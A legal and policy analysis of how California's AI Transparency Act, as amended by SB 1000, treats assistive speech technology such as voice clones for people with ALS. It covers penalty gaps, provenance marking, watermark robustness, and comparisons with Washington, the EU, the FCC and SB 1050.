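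The FTC also has an Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, which covers people who pose as governments or businesses. According to Quartz (2026), the agency has brought twelve cases under it and recovered more than $70 million. The 2025 cases the FTC lists include one against a company that allegedly posed as the tax authorities and another against a company accused of using government impersonation to sell health insurance. The rule would cover a scammer who uses a cloned voice to claim to be calling from a bank, but probably not one who clones the voice of someone's grandfather. Biometric Update reported that several federal bills on deepfakes, impersonation and fraud were before Congress in April 2026.

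All these laws punish people after the event, and somebody has to identify them first, which is harder without a mark.

The design of a tool may do more to prevent this kind of misuse. Apple's Personal Voice and Acapela's My-Own-Voice ask the speaker to read set phrases, so it is hard to clone someone who doesn't cooperate. A tool that accepts old recordings is easier to abuse, but it is also the only kind that works for people who have already lost their voices. The exemption treats both kinds alike and doesn't require providers of either to check that the speaker agreed.

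### Does the ban lose its penalty in 2029?

It appears that a provider can misuse the exemption to avoid labelling. The final text sets an end date for the $50,000 penalty but not for the ban, and it permanently excludes false assistive claims from the ordinary penalty.

| Provision | Until 31 December 2028 | From 1 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on false claims, section 22757.3(d) | In force | In force |
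| $50,000 penalty, section 22757.4.1 | Applies to false claims | Expired |
| $5,000 penalty, section 22757.4 | Excludes false claims | Still excludes them |

The drafters seem to have meant the ordinary penalty to take over in 2029 and forgotten to put the same end date on the exclusion in section 22757.4(d). They may instead have reasoned that a false claim gains a provider nothing once every assistive system has to mark its output, but that is less likely because it would have left little reason to keep the ban. The Legislature has two years to add that end date, which would take one sentence.

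From 2029, every mark must indicate whether the system is assistive, so providers that can now stay silent will have to declare this in each file.

A false statement inside a mark would probably still carry the ordinary $5,000 penalty. Section 22757.3(a) requires the mark to convey "whether" the system is designed to primarily function as assistive technology. A mark with the wrong answer doesn't convey that, so it breaches subdivision (a), and the exclusion from the penalty mentions only subdivision (d). A court is unlikely to accept a provider's argument that the exclusion should still apply because the false mark is also a false representation, since the provider would then escape the penalty by breaking two rules instead of one.

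The gap is wider for a provider that marks its files correctly but lies in its advertising. The Act would ban this but set no penalty for it. California's unfair competition law, in section 17200 of the same code, could fill much of the gap. It prohibits unlawful business practices, which lets public lawyers sue over breaches of other statutes, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It also covers misleading advertising directly. Nothing in the sections that SB 1000 amended makes the Act's own penalties the only remedy. The Act doesn't let customers sue, but a customer who lost money by buying a falsely described product might be able to sue under the unfair competition law.

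A company that falsely claims the exemption shortly before the deadline might avoid the penalty. California courts have often held that when the Legislature repeals a purely statutory penalty, unfinished cases end with it unless the repeal preserves them, and Section 22757.4.1 has no wording that does so. A company sued in November 2028 might therefore try to delay judgment until January and then argue that the $50,000 penalty no longer exists.

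## What happens when the exemption ends in 2029?

The whole Act begins to apply to assistive systems on 1 January 2029. From that day, every covered provider must also include the assistive technology indicator in its marks, set to "yes" for a speech app, for example, and "no" for an image generator.

The Act has no transition rules. The marking duty seems to arise when a system creates content, so providers wouldn't have to mark recordings made before the exemption ends. If a speech device stores its owner's favourite phrases as audio clips, a clip from 2028 could stay unmarked for years, but speech generated from a sentence typed after the exemption ends would need a mark.

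Devices already in people's homes are a bigger problem. A speech device sold in 2027 will still generate new sentences in 2029, and the marking duty in CalMatters' final text makes no exception for copies sold earlier. The developer would probably have to update the software on these devices before the deadline, which could be difficult if people keep them offline.

### The same message, one day apart

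On 31 December 2028, a woman with ALS types "Happy New Year" into an exempt speech app, saves the audio in her cloned voice and sends it to a friend through a large messaging platform. She does the same on 1 January 2029. The table assumes that the app's maker adds no marks until the law requires them, and that the mark on the second message is still intact when her friend receives it.

| What the platform or a verification tool could reveal | 31 December 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
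|---|---|---|
| AI generated the voice | No | Yes |
| The company and the system | No | Yes |
| When the system created the audio | No | Yes |
| The system is primarily assistive | No | Yes |
| Who wrote the words | No | No |
| The speaker is disabled | No | Not directly, but it's easy to guess |

The friend may not see all of this at once. The platform has to name the GenAI system and show that it made the audio, but it can leave the indicator in the fuller data that users must open separately. Someone who only glances at the label would then see the part that Disability Rights California objected to but miss the indicator meant to correct it.

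### Does the indicator meet the advocates' concerns?

The organisation worried that listeners would mistake a disabled person's words for a machine's, and that a label could reveal the disability. The indicator could help with the first concern by giving listeners an innocent explanation for a synthetic voice. But it describes the design of the software and doesn't identify who wrote the message, so a fraudster who cloned somebody's voice with a speech app would also get a "yes", and the listener might trust the message more because of it.

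The indicator would read "no" for people who speak through a general voice platform. That would be accurate, but a listener used to looking for a "yes" could take it as evidence that no disabled person is speaking. For these users, the indicator may be worse than an ordinary AI mark.

The indicator doesn't harm the woman's privacy with the friend, who knows that she has ALS, but it could reveal her disability to a stranger. It doesn't prove that a particular speaker is disabled, but most people would assume so.

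Deleting the indicator wouldn't always solve this, because the mark must also name the provider, and a company such as Tobii Dynavox is known for its speech devices. The company could choose a neutral name for its system, but it would still have to disclose its own name. The Act also lets a mark convey its information through a link to a permanent website, which adds a click but doesn't limit who can see the details.

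### Does the personal information rule protect the speaker?

A verification tool may not output personal information without consent, and section 1798.140 of the Civil Code defines what counts as personal information. The definition, which appears in the California Legislature's *AB-1008 California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), covers information that "relates to, describes, is reasonably capable of being associated with" a particular consumer, including characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, such as disability. Personal information can take the form of metadata. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *What Is "Personal Information"?*, a fact sheet for the public, also lists health information.

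The woman can therefore argue that an indicator inside her message discloses something about her, because the message is in her own voice and comes from her account.

The provider answers that the tool *must* output "system provenance data", which includes the type of system that generated the content. The indicator seems to fit this category, but the Act limits it to data that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. Whether the indicator is system provenance data or personal information therefore depends on whether it can reasonably be associated with a user. It might be system data in an anonymous narration and personal information in a message from a named person.

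A court would probably let the tool show the indicator in both cases. If a recognisable voice were enough to make the indicator personal information, the system's name and the date would be personal information too, and the tool could report almost nothing about most voice recordings. It would also be strange for the law to require an indicator in every mark and require the mark to work with the tool, but forbid the tool to display the indicator. A court could still decide otherwise if it treated disability as more sensitive than a date.

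Even if the woman won, the protection would have gaps. The definition excludes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer made available to the general public. That might include a video she posted openly, although she may not have known what its mark contained. Her argument is stronger for a message she sent to one friend. The definition also covers only California residents. The rule restricts only the tool, so anyone with other software that reads the metadata could still see the indicator.

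If the indicator counted as personal information, the consent rule would let her choose whether the tool shows it to people who doubt that she wrote her own messages or keeps it private. The required notice would warn her that she can't retract information from copies already in circulation. This would largely address the advocates' concerns, but the company's name would still appear.

### Is there a standard field for assistive technology?

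C2PA's July 2026 guidance on its metadata format doesn't include a value for assistive technology or mention plans for one. The guidance, *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), describes a field for the source of the content, with values for material that AI generated entirely, material that AI enhanced and composites with an AI element. A newer AI disclosure record can contain the type and name of the model, its scientific domain and the level of human oversight.

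Developers could add the indicator themselves. The guidance suggests custom-named fields for additional information, and C2PA (2026) says it designed the specification so that third parties could extend it to meet needs the core doesn't address. But every company might invent its own field. Platforms may ignore provenance data that doesn't fit widely adopted standards, and a field used by a single speech app arguably doesn't fit. If platforms ignored such a field, viewers would see the AI label without the explanation.

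Agreeing on a common field should be easy, since it holds one yes-or-no answer, and two years looks like enough time to do it. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that the group has more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates, so a field C2PA adopted could reasonably be called standard.

The format already lets a provider record the text that a user gave the system. This would help establish authorship by showing that the software received a finished sentence and only voiced it, but it wouldn't show who typed the sentence. C2PA warns that such text may contain personal information and says providers should obtain consent. The Act doesn't require any of this.

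C2PA metadata may also be too weak for some uses that would help disabled speakers. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) calls the format promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes purposes such as legal evidence. An AAC user who wanted to prove in court that a message wasn't hers would need other evidence as well.

### Do audio watermarks survive?

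When a device speaks aloud, only a watermark can reach the listener's phone or a recording, and it has to survive any changes to the sound on the way.

Results for calls are mixed. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested a mark intended to combat voice scams, using several codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. With G.711, a codec common in telephone networks, the software detected 98% of marked audio. It also did well with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at 96 kilobits per second. At 48 kilobits per second, it detected only 8% of marked audio and wrongly flagged half of the unmarked audio, so the result was useless. Internet voice calls often use even lower rates.

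Other researchers are designing watermarks for ordinary phone lines. *CallShield* (2026) marks speech in 40-millisecond pieces, without waiting for the rest of the sentence, and works at the low sampling rate of telephone audio. It is meant to authenticate callers, not to label AI, but it suggests that a speech device could mark live speech without an awkward pause.

Neural codecs are harder to withstand because they use AI to compress and rebuild speech, and the rebuilt version may lack the watermark. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) found that current watermarks remain vulnerable to this, but that training them with certain neural codecs gave promising protection against others. In 12 of the 14 combinations of speech model and codec tested in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), the watermark was still detectable more than half the time after eight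 passes through an unfamiliar codec. A normal voice message would go through far fewer passes, but a detection rate just above half would be poor for a legal duty.

Stronger marks may also reduce sound quality. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) describes a watermark that survives rebuilding better than earlier ones. It scored 3.03 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality, against 4.37 for an established watermark called AudioSeal, although the two scored about the same on a second measure. A slight loss might matter more to someone who uses the voice for every conversation than to a podcaster.

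These results don't establish what happens to the mark when a device speaks in a café and a friend's phone records the speech. Echo, background noise, the loudspeaker and the phone's compression would all affect the mark.

### What would a small developer have to do?

The marking duty applies "to the extent it is technically feasible", but the Act doesn't specify whether that means feasible for the industry or for the company concerned. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the original Act required a mark to convey its information as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 dropped "reasonable", so a two-person company that could mark its audio only at great expense has a weaker argument for not doing so than it would have had before.

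The company would have trouble claiming that marking saved files is infeasible. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, documentation for open-source provenance tools, shows how a developer can describe what happened to a file in a few lines of structured text. A custom field could hold the indicator. The company would also need a cryptographic key to sign the data and some time to test the result.

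Whether watermarking is feasible is more debatable for live speech. An old device may lack the processing power to add a watermark without delaying the user's sentences, and the company could reasonably call that infeasible. The same claim would be less convincing for a newer tablet. The Act also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which the 2026 evidence suggests would be hard for any audio watermark to achieve. Since the feasibility wording covers that requirement too, a small developer would presumably have to use a good existing watermark rather than invent a better one.

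Watermarks can hold little data, so many would contain only an identifier that leads to the full record on a website. The website has to be permanent, but a two-person company may not outlast its users' recordings. The company could pay a larger organisation to host the records.

### What could the Legislature do before then?

Nobody appears to have proposed a change to the 2029 date by early December 2026, when the Legislature was between sessions. The Legislature still has time to change it, because an ordinary bill signed by the end of September 2028 would normally take effect on 1 January 2029, without the two-thirds vote that an urgency measure needs. But if it waited until then, developers would spend most of 2028 preparing for duties that might never begin, so a decision in 2027 would help them much more.

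If legislators do nothing, marking will begin when the exemption ends. This is defensible if C2PA has a common field by then and platforms display it clearly. If neither has happened, assistive speech will get the ordinary AI label that the exemption postponed.

A bill extending the exemption would give the technology more time, but it would also need to extend the $50,000 penalty for false assistive claims. Otherwise, companies could still profit from false claims without facing a penalty under the Act.

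A permanent exemption would come closest to what Disability Rights California asked for. It would also leave convincing voice clones unmarked indefinitely, under a definition that nobody has tested in court.

Narrowing the indicator gives the Legislature the most design options. Deleting it would be a poor choice, because listeners would lose the explanation for the synthetic voice, and the name of a company that specializes in assistive technology would still reveal that the speaker uses it. The Legislature could let each user decide whether the indicator and the names of the company and system are public, and keep the unique identifier in the mark so that investigators could trace a fraudulent clip through the provider. It could also limit marking to saved files, not live speech, since a mark is of little use to someone standing next to the speaker.

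## How do other AI labelling rules treat assistive technology?

Other AI disclosure rules treat disabled people's tools differently, and California's legislators could borrow from them if they revisit the exemption before 2029. Washington State's law has no exemption for assistive technology, but it leaves out small developers. The European Union's AI Act has an exception for "assistive" functions, but it concerns editing, not disability. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has proposed an exemption for callers with disabilities, and SB 1050, another California law of 2026, exempts accessibility features in advertisements.

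### Washington: no exemption, but a high threshold

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) doesn't mention disability or assistive technology. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027. Its drafters probably worked from California's original Act, since it defines a covered provider with the same phrase ("creates, codes, or otherwise produces") and the same threshold of a million monthly users. Its list of minor modifications is also very similar to the one now in California's Act.

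Washington's threshold has much of the same effect as an exemption. A company that makes voice clones for a few thousand people with speech disabilities has no duties there, however its software works. California dropped its own threshold, so it needed an exemption to get the same result.

If a large company's voice feature for people losing their speech has more than a million monthly users, the company is probably exempt in California until 2029 but must mark the audio in Washington from February 2027. It could mark audio only for users in Washington, but marking everything may be simpler. Users in California would then have their speech marked almost two years before the state requires it.

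Washington's law also doesn't apply to "business-to-business uses, sales, licensing, or distribution" of generative AI. This resembles the exemption for business customers that TechNet failed to get in SB 1000, and it could help some AAC users. If an app's maker licenses a general platform's voice model, the platform can argue that the deal is business-to-business, and the app's maker is probably too small for the law to cover. The argument is weaker for apps that require each user to open an account with the platform, because the user is then a consumer.

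Washington's marks may reveal less than California's. The state requires provenance data that lets people assess whether a particular provider's system created or materially altered the content. The law doesn't require the date, the name of the system or a statement that the system is assistive, and a provider may not be required to include information about an identifiable person. A mark could still point to a company known for speech devices, but developers have more freedom than in California to avoid revealing that a system is assistive.

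### The European Union: "assistive" editing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, with an exception for systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing". "Assistive" here describes software that helps somebody edit, whether or not that person has a disability. A program that corrects the lighting in a photograph might qualify. A voice clone that speaks a typed sentence isn't editing anything, because there was no recording to edit.

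The exception is closer to California's list of minor modifications than to its assistive technology exemption, because the exception and the list both depend on how much the software changes existing material.

The EU AI Act's transparency duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's press release of 10 June, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). California's original Act became operative on the same day. The EU code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance, according to its summary, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

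Signing the code could be a lot of work for a small maker of speech apps. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to testing their marking and detection before putting a system on the market, and to keeping a documented compliance process up to date. Their solutions must also perform well under various conditions, which current audio watermarks don't always do. A company can decline to sign, but Article 50 still applies to it.

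### The FCC: an exemption for the caller

Federal law affects phone calls more directly than California's Act does. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits most calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that this restriction covers AI voices and voice clones.

Congress was thinking of automated mass calls. But a man with ALS who rings a plumber's mobile and speaks through a voice clone is also using an artificial voice, and the plumber may not have agreed to such a call. Voiceitt, whose software recognises non-standard speech, asked the FCC in March 2024 not to stop people with speech disabilities from using AI to make themselves understood on the phone.

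The FCC responded in August 2024 by proposing an exemption in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). In the same notice, it proposed that callers using an AI voice disclose this at the start of each call, and asked whether they should play a special tone. Without the exemption, the man with ALS would have had to begin his call to the plumber with an announcement about AI. This announcement would be much more intrusive than California's hidden mark, so an exemption would matter more to him under the FCC's rules.

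The proposed wording, which the FCC published in the Federal Register that September, has three parts:

- an individual with a speech or hearing disability makes the call
- the caller uses technology "designed to facilitate the ability of such individuals to communicate" by artificial voice over the telephone
- the call contains no advertising or telemarketing

The user must therefore have a disability, and the technology must also meet a design condition. That condition is looser than California's because it omits the word "primarily". A general voice platform that put some effort into serving people with speech loss might meet it.

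Callers would not have to prove that they have a disability. The FCC thought requiring proof could burden them and invade their privacy, and it had no basis yet for expecting abuse. But it asked the public whether scammers might exploit the exemption and how to prevent that.

The test is based on the caller partly because the TRACED Act of 2019 requires any exemption of this kind to specify who may make the calls, whom they may call and how many calls they may make. The FCC declined to propose a limit on the number of calls because disabled people would then have to count them. California's legislators had no such requirements to meet when choosing their test.

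The text of the proposed rule also didn't match the FCC's stated aim. The FCC wrote that it wanted to free disabled callers from the rules on consent and identification, and it presented the exemption as an example of calls that might not need the AI announcement. But the exemption appears only in the rules on consent, and the amended paragraph requiring the announcement has no exception for these calls. The FCC would have needed to fix this before adopting the proposal.

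#### Could the FCC have changed the definition instead?

The FCC also asked whether it could define "artificial or prerecorded voice" to exclude technology designed to help disabled people communicate. That would have been a design test, like California's. In reply comments published by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, consumer advocates supported this approach for assistive devices that generate a voice with AI. They thought the rules should focus on calls likely to deceive people, such as those that use a cloned voice to misrepresent who is calling.

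The FCC asked how it could reconcile a new definition with its 2020 ruling on "soundboard" calls, in which a live agent listens and chooses which recorded phrases to play. The agency had decided that the agent's presence didn't take these calls outside the law, because the voice was still a recording even though a person chose the words. Disability Rights California's argument about human-authored speech would face the same difficulty.

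#### Did the FCC adopt the proposal?

The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted it. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (12 May 2026) describes a pending House bill that would require robocalls to disclose when AI is emulating a human being. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the FCC had already imposed that duty. This evidence is indirect and concerns the announcement rather than the disability exemption.

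The FCC may have considered a request from political callers more quickly. Swenson (2026) reported on 7 October, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, that the agency was considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobiles. A decision could have come within weeks.

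### SB 1050: an exemption for accessibility features

SB 1050 requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning realistic AI-generated people or voices that aren't recognisable as anyone in particular. Governor Newsom signed it on 16 September 2026, two weeks before SB 1000. SB 1050 has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 16 June, TechNet's Robert Boykin asked for an exemption for AI captioning, audio description and sign language overlays, according to the CalMatters transcript. He argued that these features serve consumers with disabilities and pose no risk of deception.

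The final law contains a similar exception, though it names none of the three. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), the law doesn't apply if the use of generative AI "solely involves the language translation of a human performer or other accessibility features". The exception has no end date. The law doesn't define accessibility features, but TechNet's examples are very clear ones.

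Captions probably didn't need the exception, because text on a screen isn't a performer. Audio description needs it more, because the law counts a synthetic voice as prominent if it provides the narration. Without the exception, an advertiser who added an AI narrator for blind viewers might have had to disclose it. A realistic sign-language avatar could raise the same problem, but a cartoon one wouldn't.

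The word "solely" limits the exception. If an advertisement features an AI-generated actor and also has AI audio description, the advertiser must still disclose the actor.

A woman with ALS might appear in a bank's advertisement and speak through a clone of her own voice. If people can recognise the voice as hers, it isn't a synthetic performer, so the advertiser doesn't need the exception. If she uses a stock AI voice, the advertiser could rely on the exception, because the AI only lets her speak. This is sensible, because one of the law's two suggested disclosures is "no human performer is depicted", which would be absurd when she is on the screen.

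If the bank's audio description comes from a general voice platform, SB 1050 doesn't require the bank to tell viewers that the narrator is synthetic, but SB 1000 still requires the platform to put a hidden mark in the narrator's voice. SB 1050's exception depends on what the AI does in the advertisement, not on what the developer designed the system to do.

### One voice under three tests

A retired bus driver with ALS has a clone of his voice on a general voice platform. He types "start without me", and the platform turns it into audio that he sends to his brother. The table shows whether the audio would need a mark under a design test, a user test or a feature test alone, and what happens if the facts change.

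| Situation | Design test | User test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|---|
| He sends the message from the general platform | Mark | No mark | No mark |
| He sends it from a dedicated speech app | No mark | No mark | No mark |
| He uses the platform to voice a cartoon villain | Mark | No mark | Probably mark |
| His grandson, who can speak, sends a message from the speech app | No mark | Mark | Unclear |

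The feature test arguably works best for the driver, since it leaves his own speech unmarked and treats his cartoon like anyone else's. How it treats the grandson's message is unclear, because a feature might stop counting as an accessibility feature when someone who doesn't need it uses it.

The real rules are all more complicated than this. If the driver phoned his brother instead, the FCC's wording would protect him only if the platform counted as technology designed to help people like him. In Washington, the answer would depend mainly on how many people use the platform.

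The rules also place duties on different people, which may explain much of the difference between them. The FCC's rules apply to callers, who know whether they have a disability. SB 1050 applies to advertisers, who know why they used AI in a finished advertisement. The AI Transparency Act applies to developers, who know what they designed their software for but don't know whether a user has a disability unless the user tells them.
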